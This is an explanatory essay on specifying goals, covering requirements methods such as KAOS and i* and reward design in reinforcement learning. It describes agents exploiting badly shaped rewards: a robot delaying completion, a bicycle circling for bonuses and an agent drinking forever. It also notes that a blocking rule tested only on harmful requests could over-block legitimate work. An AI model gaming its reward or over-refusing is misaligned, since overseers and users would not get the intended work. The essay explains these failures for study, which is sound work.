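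| Leaf goal | Agent | Part of |
|---|---|---|
| Press the accelerator exactly when wanting to start | Driver | M |
| Rev up exactly when the accelerator is down | Engine | M |
| Read "up" exactly when the engine revs up | Engine sensor | M |
| Send "off" exactly when the sensor reads "up" | Controller software | S |
| Release the brake exactly when the signal is "off" | Brake motor | M |

Only one of the five leaf goals is for the programmers to implement. The other four are assumptions about a person and some hardware. If any of them is false, the argument that the brake will do what the driver wants fails.

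### Looking for obstacles and conflicts

Obstacle analysis is a systematic way to question these assumptions. The analyst negates an assumption and looks for circumstances that would make the negation true. For example, the assumption that the engine revs up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator is false if the engine revs up when nobody has touched the pedal. Air conditioning can cause this because it raises the engine speed when it starts, so a car waiting on a hill on a hot day could release its own handbrake.

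People who know the domain then judge how likely and how serious each obstacle is. If an obstacle matters, the analyst changes the goals or the assumptions. For example, van Lamsweerde suggests releasing the brake only if the engine revs up and the air conditioning is off. Taken literally, this would disable the automatic release for anyone who drives with the air conditioning on. He also suggests returning to the OR branches and choosing the button, which doesn't rely on the engine speed.

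In an obstacle analysis of the thrust reverser, engineers would ask how an aircraft could be moving on the runway without producing wheel pulses. An engineer who knows about aquaplaning would think of it quickly. But if nobody involved knows about it, and nobody has recorded it as a fact about runways, they can't discover it through the analysis.

Goals can also conflict, often only under particular circumstances, which KAOS calls boundary conditions. For example, pilots should be able to use reverse thrust as soon as they land, and the reversers should never deploy in flight. The control system can meet both goals as long as its sensors reliably distinguish flight from landing. When only one landing gear has touched down, or a sensor has failed, the designers have to decide which mistake is worse.

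Designers can weaken one of the goals, give one priority, or add equipment that makes the boundary condition rarer. An emergency override like the one the Warsaw commission wanted Airbus to study would weaken the goal of never deploying the reversers in flight, because a pilot could use it while still airborne. Obstacle analysis might identify that risk, but it can't determine whether the override is worth it.

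### Soft goals and i*

Many goals, such as making a handbrake convenient and easy to trust, have no clear point at which a system has achieved them. Requirements engineers call these soft goals. Van Lamsweerde, in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2004), uses the term "quality goals" and explains that analysts use them to compare alternatives. A button is less convenient than automatic release, but it is also less likely to release the brake by accident. Analysts can mark each option as helping or hurting each soft goal, which shows designers the trade-offs but leaves the choice to them.

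A team can also replace a soft goal such as convenience with a measurable one, for example "nine out of ten new drivers can set off without reading the manual". The team can test this, but it only approximates convenience, because a brake could pass the test and still annoy people in daily use.

The i* framework (pronounced "i star"), which Eric Yu introduced in the 1990s, models what people and systems depend on each other for. One agent can depend on another to achieve a goal, perform a task or provide a resource. For example, an online shop may depend on a courier to deliver parcels by Friday (a goal), scan each parcel at every depot (a task) and supply tracking numbers (a resource). It may also depend on the courier for a soft goal, such as being polite at the door.

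A goal differs from a task here in the same way that it differs from a procedure. With a goal dependency, the courier chooses the route and the vehicle, while with a task dependency, the shop prescribes what the courier does. Either way, the shop is vulnerable if the courier fails. Drawing the dependencies makes this easier to see before anyone decides what the shop's software should do, and the shop might want a second courier more than better software.

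### What KAOS projects cost

By 2004, a spin-off company from van Lamsweerde's university had used KAOS in about 20 industrial projects, including work on air traffic control, drug dispatching and supermarket discounts. Van Lamsweerde reports that a medium-sized project took 3 to 8 person-months, with one or two consultants working for two to five months. The requirements documents were typically 100 to 300 pages long. The models for the seven systems whose sizes he gives contained between 56 and 640 goals.

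| Activity | Share of effort |
|---|---|
| Interviews | 16% |
| Transcripts, summaries and other source material | 27% |
| Modelling goals, objects, agents and operations | 33% |
| Checking the model with stakeholders, negotiating and revising | 9% |
| Other | 15% |

In a six-month project for one person, interviews would take about a month and modelling about two. Most of the projects involved no formal analysis, but the consultants still used the proven patterns informally to spot missing goals and overlooked alternatives.

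According to van Lamsweerde, most customers agreed that the requirements documents were far better than any they had seen before. Managers paid close attention to the goal diagrams and cared much less about the more technical models. But these are the impressions of the method's inventor, who doesn't compare the projects with similar ones that used another method. Customers' opinions of a document also don't show whether the finished system served them better. Van Lamsweerde acknowledges that the benefits of requirements methods are hard to measure, and that people tend to see requirements documents as big, complex, outdated and remote from the product they are paying for.

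He also says that unskilled analysts have difficulty building a good goal model, and that several projects lacked a simple way to reason about goals that a system meets only some of the time, such as in 95% of cases.

### When people learn what they want by using the system

A more basic objection is that people often can't state their goals in advance because they discover them by using a system. A driver may not realise how often they hold a car on the brake while revving the engine until the handbrake starts releasing itself. A new system can also change the behaviour that its designers studied. Jackson notes that the relevant assumptions are about the world after the machine is installed, and that human habits and traffic patterns are notoriously hard to predict.

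Analysts usually respond by iterating. They build a model, show it to stakeholders, revise it, and revise it again once people have used a first version of the system. Van Lamsweerde expects these revisions and recommends planning for later versions, including features that drivers might want once they are used to an automatic handbrake. The goal tree helps because it records which assumptions each part of the specification depends on. If a manufacturer changes the air conditioning so that it no longer affects the engine speed, the engineers can find the affected goals without rereading the whole document.

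I think that reply works best for systems whose mistakes are cheap.

A shop can release an order list, wait for complaints and correct it the same week. An aircraft manufacturer can't find errors in its braking logic that way, so it has more reason to pay for months of analysis first. But showing people a diagram is a weak substitute for letting them use the software, and in the KAOS projects, the activity that included checking the model with stakeholders took only 9% of the effort.

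### Applying these methods to AI agents

Several papers from 2026 examine whether goal-oriented methods still work when the agent is an AI model that chooses its own actions. *4D-ARE* (2026) says that KAOS and i* assume agents behave consistently, whereas language models are probabilistic. It adds that these methods treat obstacles as exceptions, while AI agents need, from the start, a list of things they must not do. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) says that in the older methods an engineer writes the agent's reasoning by hand, whereas prompts and tool descriptions shape a language model's behaviour.

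The objection about consistency is only partly right. KAOS has always included human agents, and nobody can guarantee that a driver will press the accelerator exactly when they want to start. An analyst can treat a language model the same way, as a component that will probably do what the design expects but needs checking. But van Lamsweerde concedes that there is little support for requirements that hold only with some probability, and nearly all requirements for language models are like this.

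*Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) starts from Zave and Jackson's condition. A request such as "prepare for a business trip" is too incomplete to serve as a specification, so Park's framework completes it at the time of the request, using company policies and other recorded knowledge. The agent then acts, checks what happened in the world and adds the confirmed result to its knowledge before acting again. For example, after a booking service accepts a request, the agent still has to look for a confirmation before treating the seat as booked. Skipping that check would repeat the error at Three Mile Island, where an indicator showed a command as if it were a result. Park applies the framework to two scenarios, business travel and industrial equipment management, and calls the outcome a conceptual proof.

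In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) argue that i* and KAOS cannot express levels of permission, approvals, or the handover of control to a person. They propose two documents. In the first, a team must justify using an agent instead of something simpler and state in advance what improvement would make it worthwhile. Their example for an agent that coordinates hospital discharges is a reduction of at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. A proposed code review agent fails four of the six criteria, so the team would use a single prompted model instead.

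The second document sets out what the agent may do. The hospital agent may read a patient's chart without asking, but a clinician has to approve any discharge instructions it drafts, and it may never sign a discharge order. The document also specifies when the agent must stop trying, which Arora and colleagues regard as a requirement in its own right. They consulted two experienced practitioners and worked through the two examples on paper, but they haven't yet tested the documents on a real system.

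*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) applies i* and soft goals to AI agents and checks its design patterns against source code. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, go further and run experiments. They use a KAOS model to decide in advance when an agent should carry on, reconsider or hand over to a person. Their main example is an agent that reminds elderly people to take medication. It computes a risk score from 0 to 1:

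score = min(1, P × S / T).

Here P grows with the number of recent prompts from the agent, S (unrelated to the interface specification) measures how slowly or reluctantly the person responds, and T is the person's remaining trust. After two unanswered prompts, the example values P = 0.135, S = 1.58 and T = 0.8 give a score of about 0.27. After five, the score is about 0.56. The agent must switch to more protective actions at 0.6 and hand over to a person at a higher threshold.

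In 100 simulated runs with a frozen sensor, this rule had a silent failure rate of zero, compared with 96% for a rule that relied on the sensor alone. This is weak evidence of how the rule would perform in real homes, because the researchers generated the data themselves and a rule that relies on a sensor alone is bound to do badly when the sensor freezes.

They also applied the rule to recorded behaviour from seven language models on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents. The share of the 208 scenarios blocked rose from 84.1% to 90.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 95.5% to 100% for GPT-OSS-120B. For the other five models, the share started below 7% and changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Keyword searches of chat replies probably understated how often those five refused.

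Almohammadi and colleagues conclude that the rule can strengthen a model's safety training but can't replace it. Even the improvement for the two stronger models is hard to interpret, because all the scenarios are harmful. A rule that blocked every request would score 100%, so the test doesn't measure how often this rule would block legitimate work. The researchers also applied the rule after the fact, using severity weights they had assigned to each category of harm. A deployed agent would have to recognise the category itself.

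## How a learning system is given a goal, and what a reward can express

Requirements engineers try to write statements precise enough for a programmer to build from. Nobody knows how to write such a statement for some tasks, such as recognising a cat in a photograph. But almost anyone can label a thousand photographs "cat" or "no cat", and machine learning uses those labels in place of a written statement.

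In his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, Andrej Karpathy describes training neural networks as a new way of programming. The programmer supplies a goal instead of explicit instructions, such as matching a set of example inputs and outputs or winning at Go. The programmer also supplies a rough skeleton of the program, which is the architecture of a neural network. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. An optimisation process then searches for weights that meet the goal. Karpathy compares the data set and the architecture to source code, and training to compiling it. If the network fails on a rare case, the programmer adds labelled examples of that case and trains it again.

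Karpathy expected this approach to spread wherever a program is hard to write but easy to evaluate repeatedly. He also warned that people may have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't, and that a network can pick up biases from its training data without anyone noticing.

### A data set and a loss function as the specification

In supervised learning, the data set consists of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and the desired outputs y₁, …, yₙ. A loss function, ℓ, measures how bad each error is. Training looks for a model f with a low average loss:

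(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

Suppose the data set contains two examples: an input of 1 should give 2, and an input of 2 should give 4. The model is f(x) = wx, where w is the weight to be learned, and the loss is the square of the error. The average loss is 2.5(w − 2)². Training starts from an arbitrary weight, say 0, and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the loss. The slope at 0 is −10, so a step of one tenth of the slope's size takes w to 1. The next two steps take it to 1.5 and 1.75, and it keeps approaching 2. The program learns to double its input without anyone writing an instruction to do so.

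The choice of loss function also affects the result. Suppose five identical parcels took 1, 1, 2, 2 and 14 days to reach the same town. A model that minimises squared error will predict the mean, 4 days, while a model that minimises absolute error will predict the median, 2 days. Neither prediction may suit a shop that mainly wants to avoid promising delivery dates it can't meet.

The data set and the loss function together serve as the requirements, R, and the trained model is the implementation, P. The evaluator, E, is usually a test set of labelled examples that the developers kept out of training. One of the environment assumptions, M, is that future inputs will resemble the examples.

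Sometimes the training examples favor the wrong program. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they considered cancerous, so the ink helped to predict the labels, and a model that ignored it would have met the specification less well.

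### When many models pass the same test

Even when the examples contain no such trap, they may not fully determine which model the training process produces. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out examples. Arbitrary details of the training then determine which one the developers get.

Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard set of equations, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and only this difference can be estimated from early case counts. If β = 0.3 and D = 10, the rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day. If β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is also 0.2, since 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. But at the peak of the epidemic, about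 30% of the population is infected at once under the first pair of values, and less than 5% under the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the equations to simulated early data, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the initial value of D used in the fitting.

To look for the same effect in neural networks, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that determines arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. They then tested every copy on ordinary photographs and on heavily altered versions of them.

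| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs also did little to predict its score on altered ones. The recorded requirement didn't cover pixelated photographs, so all 50 copies met it about equally well. A larger model, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, was more accurate on every test, but its copies also varied more on altered photographs than on ordinary ones.

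Some variation between copies is only noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) argues that training runs can get noticeably different scores on a finite test set while differing very little in underlying accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their copies varied about as much as random errors would cause on the ordinary photographs, but more than chance could easily explain on photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. The seed therefore seems to matter most for inputs that differ from the training data.

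In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found a similar pattern in speech recognition. They trained the adjustable parts of one model on 460 hours of audiobooks six times, using a different seed each time. The word error rate, roughly the share of words a system gets wrong, varied across the six runs by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings. The run that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the effect of the seed but didn't eliminate it. The study covers only English and one family of models, so the effect could be larger or smaller for other languages or models.

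As a remedy, D'Amour and colleagues propose testing directly for the behaviour an application needs. In another of their experiments, ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. A clinic that owns such a camera could test several models on its own photographs before choosing one.

### The reward hypothesis

Training on labelled examples requires someone to know the right output for each input. People can often recognise when a robot has crossed an office well without knowing the best movement at every moment. A designer can instead score the robot's behaviour and use reinforcement learning to find a policy with a high score.

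The score is usually the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, meaning the state, the action and the state that follows. Most reinforcement learning algorithms require a reward of this kind, according to Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*.

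The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that maximising the expected sum of a single number can capture "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". If this is true, designers never need another way to state goals, although they may still have trouble finding the right numbers.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out when the hypothesis holds. They define a history as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a ranking of histories and of gambles between them. They prove that a Markov reward can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions.

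| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options are comparable, even if they are equally good | Be just and merciful, with no ranking when the two conflict |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Prefer route A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change their order | Deliver as much as possible while keeping average energy use below a limit |
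| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Never accept any extra risk of injury for the sake of speed |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | In the second room, do the opposite of what was done in the first |

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. If a ranking meets them, a single number u can represent the value of each history. The reward for a step could then simply be the increase in u, but calculating it might require the whole history. The fifth condition makes a Markov reward possible. If t is the first step and h is everything after it, then

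u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Because γ(t) is between 0 and 1, the first step can shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse their order.

Whether the hypothesis is true therefore depends on which goals count. Bowling and colleagues restrict it to goals that people can express rationally. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis rules out goals that are incomparable or have no common measure, and recommends being open to other languages for expressing them.

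### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward function. They don't think it is enough for Alice to name a goal or a best policy, because this leaves Bob's other options unranked. For example, Bob could fail by walking into a fire or by standing still, and Alice probably considers the fire much worse. They propose three other ways to define a task:

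- **A set of acceptable policies.** The reward should make every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse.
- **A partial ordering of policies.** Alice might rank some policies as great, some as good and some as terrible, and not care about the rest.
- **A partial ordering of trajectories.** Alice ranks particular sequences of states and actions. She might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under 30 steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point in under 20.

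For each definition, some tasks provably have no suitable Markov reward. The simplest proof uses two states and two actions. Suppose a robot alternates between a north room and a south room, whatever it does. Each room has a red button and a green button, and the robot presses one on every visit. Alice will accept any policy that presses different colours in the two rooms.

| Policy | North room | South room | Acceptable? |
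|---|---|---|---|
| RG | Red | Green | Yes |
| GR | Green | Red | Yes |
| RR | Red | Red | No |
| GG | Green | Green | No |

Now suppose some Markov reward makes both acceptable policies optimal.

1. RG is optimal, so red is an optimal choice in the north room and green is an optimal choice in the south room.
2. GR is optimal, so green is also an optimal choice in the north room and red is also an optimal choice in the south room.
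3. Both buttons are therefore optimal in both rooms.
4. A policy that makes an optimal choice in every room is optimal, so RR and GG are optimal too.

This contradicts the requirement that RR and GG be worse. Letting the acceptable policies differ slightly in value doesn't help here. The value of each policy is the sum of what it earns in the north room and what it earns in the south room, so

value of RG + value of GR = value of RR + value of GG.

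If both acceptable policies were worth more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right.

The task breaks Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition because the robot's first step reverses which continuation is better. After the robot presses red in the north room, green is the better choice in the south room, but after it presses green in the north room, red is better.

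Alice could avoid the problem by choosing RG and giving up GR. A Markov reward can make optimal any single policy that picks one definite action in each state and ignores the past. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), the designer can give +1 when the agent follows the policy and −1 when it doesn't. But this requires the designer to know the right action in every state, so the reward is a procedure written as numbers and loses the main advantage of stating a goal.

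Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people want done, so this experiment doesn't show how often designers would run into the problem.

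### Giving the reward a memory

In the two-room task, the correct button depends on which button the robot pressed last, but a Markov reward can't depend on that. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) solves such problems by adding a small memory. A reward machine has a fixed number of internal states. Events in the environment move it from one state to another, and its current state determines which rewards the agent can earn.

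In one of their examples, a robot has to take coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Robot reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

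The robot earns a reward for arriving at the office only if it has already collected the coffee. This reward isn't Markov if the state is the robot's location alone, but adding the machine state makes it Markov, so a standard algorithm can learn from it. If the building has 100 locations, the algorithm has to learn what to do in 200 situations.

A machine that remembers the last colour also fixes the two-room task. The first press earns nothing, and every later press earns 1 if its colour differs from the previous one. The robot earns the most by alternating colours, starting with either. The impossibility proof no longer applies because being in the north room after pressing red is now a different situation from being there after pressing green, and each has only one optimal button.

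The extra memory gives the algorithm more situations to learn about. But an algorithm with access to the machine can use its structure, for example by learning to fetch the coffee and to deliver it as separate problems. In experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, algorithms that did this needed less experience to learn.

A more persistent problem is that someone has to provide detectors for events such as "has reached the coffee". This is easy in a simulator, which already stores the location of every object, but much harder with a camera. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, report that almost all research of this kind uses hand-made detectors. They instead trained detectors on labelled recordings, which shifts the work to collecting and labelling data. If a detector mistakes a cup of tea for coffee, the robot can receive its full reward for delivering tea.

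Reward machines also can't express every task that depends on the past. A reward machine has a fixed number of internal states, so it can't count without limit. It therefore can't reward a robot for visiting two rooms equally often over an unlimited period.

### Stating the task in temporal logic

A reward machine spells out the stages of a task. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) therefore calls it a procedural representation of an objective and contrasts it with linear temporal logic, which is declarative. With the symbols □ and ◇ from the handbrake example (here without a time limit), ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the coffee task is

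◇(coffee ∧ ◇office) ∧ □¬decoration.

The formula requires the robot to eventually reach the coffee and then the office, and never to step on a decoration. The learning system looks for the policy most likely to make the formula true. The formula is slightly stricter than the machine, which stops checking for decorations once the robot has delivered the coffee.

A goal is much harder to learn when it includes the word "never." Suppose a policy has a one in ten million chance of breaking a decoration at each step. It has about a 90% chance of getting through a million steps without breaking any, but if it runs forever, it is certain to break one. A million steps of experience usually can't distinguish this policy from a perfectly safe one.

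*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves a general result of this kind. If no fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether a formula is true, no algorithm can guarantee that it will probably find a nearly optimal policy after a limited amount of experience. The guarantee is possible if a fixed number of steps is always enough. A designer could therefore make it possible by requiring the robot to avoid decorations for 1,000 steps, but this is a weaker goal.

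Subramani and colleagues, who compared 17 ways of specifying objectives, prove that reward machines and temporal logic can each express tasks that the other can't. The 2026 work concludes that temporal logic is the more expressive of the two because it compares which sequences of events each language can describe, and reward machines can't describe infinite ones. The proof instead concerns how each language ranks policies. A temporal logic formula is either true or false of a run, whereas a reward machine can give a robot more reward for delivering more coffee. Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the 17 methods is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise.

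### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, look at three kinds of task that are common in practice. The first has several objectives. Suppose a delivery robot serves two floors, and the building's manager wants the worse-served floor to get as many deliveries as possible.

| Policy | Deliveries to floor 1 | Deliveries to floor 2 | Deliveries to the worse-served floor |
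|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The manager ranks C above both A and B. A weighted sum, which multiplies each floor's deliveries by a positive weight and adds the results, cannot produce this ranking. The average of A and B is 5 deliveries to each floor, so at least one of them will score higher than C whatever the weights. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward can express a combination of objectives, a weighted sum can express it too. Rules such as "safety first, then speed" or "maximise speed subject to a minimum level of safety" therefore have no equivalent Markov reward, except in trivial cases.

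Keeping the objectives separate can solve the problem, as Miura (2023) shows for the two-room task in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*. Suppose the robot starts in the north room, each press of the red button counts as 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The totals are 0 for GG, about 4.7 for GR, about 5.3 for RG and 10 for RR. Requiring a total of at least 2 and at most 8 selects exactly the two acceptable policies, GR and RG. Maximising a single total can't select both and exclude the others, because their totals fall between those of GG and RR.

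The second kind of task involves risk. Many people would prefer a certain reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model this preference as maximising the expected value of a curved function of the total reward, such as its square root. An agent with nothing so far would then choose the certain reward, because √5 ≈ 2.24 is more than 0.5 × √11 ≈ 1.66. An agent that already has 100 would gamble, because √105 ≈ 10.25 is less than 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √111 ≈ 10.27. The right choice therefore depends on past rewards, which a Markov reward does not take into account.

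Skalse and Abate prove that with a discount factor of at least 0.5, replacing one Markov reward with another cannot make the total reward for every possible trajectory a curved function of the original total. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew and colleagues quote a claim by David Silver and colleagues that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse preferences. The proof conflicts with this claim. The claim can still be true if the state includes the total reward so far, but the agent then has many more situations to learn about.

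The third kind of task concerns what an agent could do. "Always be able to return to the starting point" requires the robot to avoid places it can't return from, even if it never actually goes back. If the designer knows that one door locks behind the robot, a penalty for going through that door is enough. But no single Markov reward expresses the instruction in every building, because the same movement may be reversible in one building and irreversible in another. Skalse and Abate argue that listing the dangerous places in advance defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which people often use in environments they don't know in detail. Linear temporal logic doesn't help either, because its formulas describe only what happens.

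A task can be learnable even if it has no suitable Markov reward. Researchers have developed specialised algorithms for several such goals across all three kinds, including "safety first" rules and avoiding side effects.

### Impossible rewards and undiscovered ones

When a trained agent misbehaves, the designer needs to know whether a suitable reward exists. If a robot scuffs the walls on its way to the office, the designer may have forgotten to include a penalty for scuffs. Choosing the size of the penalty is difficult, since few people can say how bad a scuffed wall is compared with a late coffee, but the designer can keep adjusting it. In the two-room task, no suitable reward exists, so the designer has to add a memory, use more than one objective or give up one of the acceptable policies.

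Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that distinguishes these cases in small environments. It calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, then writes the task as linear equations and inequalities with the rewards as unknowns. It either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm is efficient, but it needs a complete description of the environment and a precise definition of the task, and designers of real systems rarely have either. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having one that works in both.

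The answer also depends on what it means to express a task. If only the best policy matters, a reward of +1 for following it and −1 for departing from it is enough. Skalse and Abate use a stricter standard, under which the reward must rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment often stops before it finds the best one. Under the +1 and −1 reward, a robot that makes one wrong move and knocks over a visitor can score higher than one that takes several harmless detours.

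## How people write reward functions and where they go wrong

Even when a suitable reward function exists, it can be hard to find. The most obvious choice is to reward only success, such as giving 1 when a robot reaches its target and 0 otherwise, but this reward is sparse, meaning that almost every step earns nothing. Training starts from mostly random behaviour and reinforces whatever scores well. If reaching the target takes ten correct moves in a row, with four possible moves each time, a random attempt succeeds about once in a million (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). Until one succeeds, every attempt scores zero, so the algorithm can't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure.

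Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, such as one for getting closer to the target. This is called reward shaping, and it can easily change which behaviour is best.

### A robot that does better by waiting

Suppose a designer gives a robot 1 point for each step it spends beside the target and 10 points for reaching it, which ends the episode (one attempt at the task). The robot is beside the target with 100 steps left.

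| Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Reach the target at once | 10 |
| Wait beside it for all 100 steps | 100 |
| Wait for 99 steps, then reach it | 109 |

The best policy puts off finishing until the last moment, and a robot without a clock does best by never finishing. Discounting later rewards doesn't help much, because waiting is still worth about 63 with a discount factor of 0.99. Finishing at once is best only when the factor is below 0.9, but then a target 50 steps away counts for almost nothing.

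*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on rewards written by language models, warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer episodes because they accumulate. A single bonus for first getting close to the goal doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which behaviour scores best.

Potential-based shaping avoids the problem. The designer gives each state a number, Φ, called its potential, which is higher for more promising states and zero for any state that ends the episode. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

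F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. In the example, let Φ be 1 beside the target and 0 everywhere else, and ignore discounting. The robot gains 1 when it arrives beside the target, gets nothing for waiting there, and loses 1 when it leaves, whether it walks away or reaches the target. If it walks up and finishes, it earns 1 + (10 − 1) = 10. If it walks up and away five times first, it still earns 10. If it walks up and waits, it earns 1.

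This works because the bonuses cancel. Over an episode of T steps, their discounted sum is

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state),

since every state in between contributes its potential once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the episode runs to its natural end, the first term is zero, and the sum depends only on where the robot started. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves their order alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the best policy stays the same. They also proved that no other form of added reward guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the environment. One of their cautionary examples is a simulated bicycle that can ride in circles to collect a bonus for progress.

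The guarantee doesn't cover learning speed. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid through the single gap in a line of lava. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance had no detectable effect on learning speed and more than doubled lava deaths early in training.

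The deaths came from the potential, which ran from −1 at the start to 0 at the target but also had to be 0 in lava, because lava ends the episode. Halfway across, stepping into lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the target earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode the agent gains nothing by dying, since death and success bring the same total bonus and only success brings the task's own reward. But an algorithm that has barely started learning still responds to the 0.5. Giving a bonus for moving closer with no penalty for moving away worked even less well, and none of 20 agents learned the task.

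*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding a constant to the potential function can improve learning without changing the best policy.

### What thirty practitioners wrote

Most designers adjust the reward until the agent behaves well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. The researchers then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, 17 of them PhD students, spend an hour designing a reward.

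The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while it is thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. Success is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They could have copied the true measure, since all the algorithms on offer could learn from it, but 97% shaped the reward anyway. One participant's numbers were typical of how people approached the task:

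| State | True measure | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the reward seems to rank the states sensibly by how pleasant they are. Drinking earns 0.3 per step. The walk to the food can take nine steps on the small grid, and the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of finishing a walk that long before it is thirsty again. Once thirsty, it loses 1 point per step on the way back to the water.

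Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants scored each state by how good it was in itself, although the algorithms maximise the sum of rewards over time. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the correct optimal policy, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 of the 30 participants wrote rewards that failed to express a task with four numbers in it. Limits on what rewards can express did not cause these failures, because a simple, correct reward existed.

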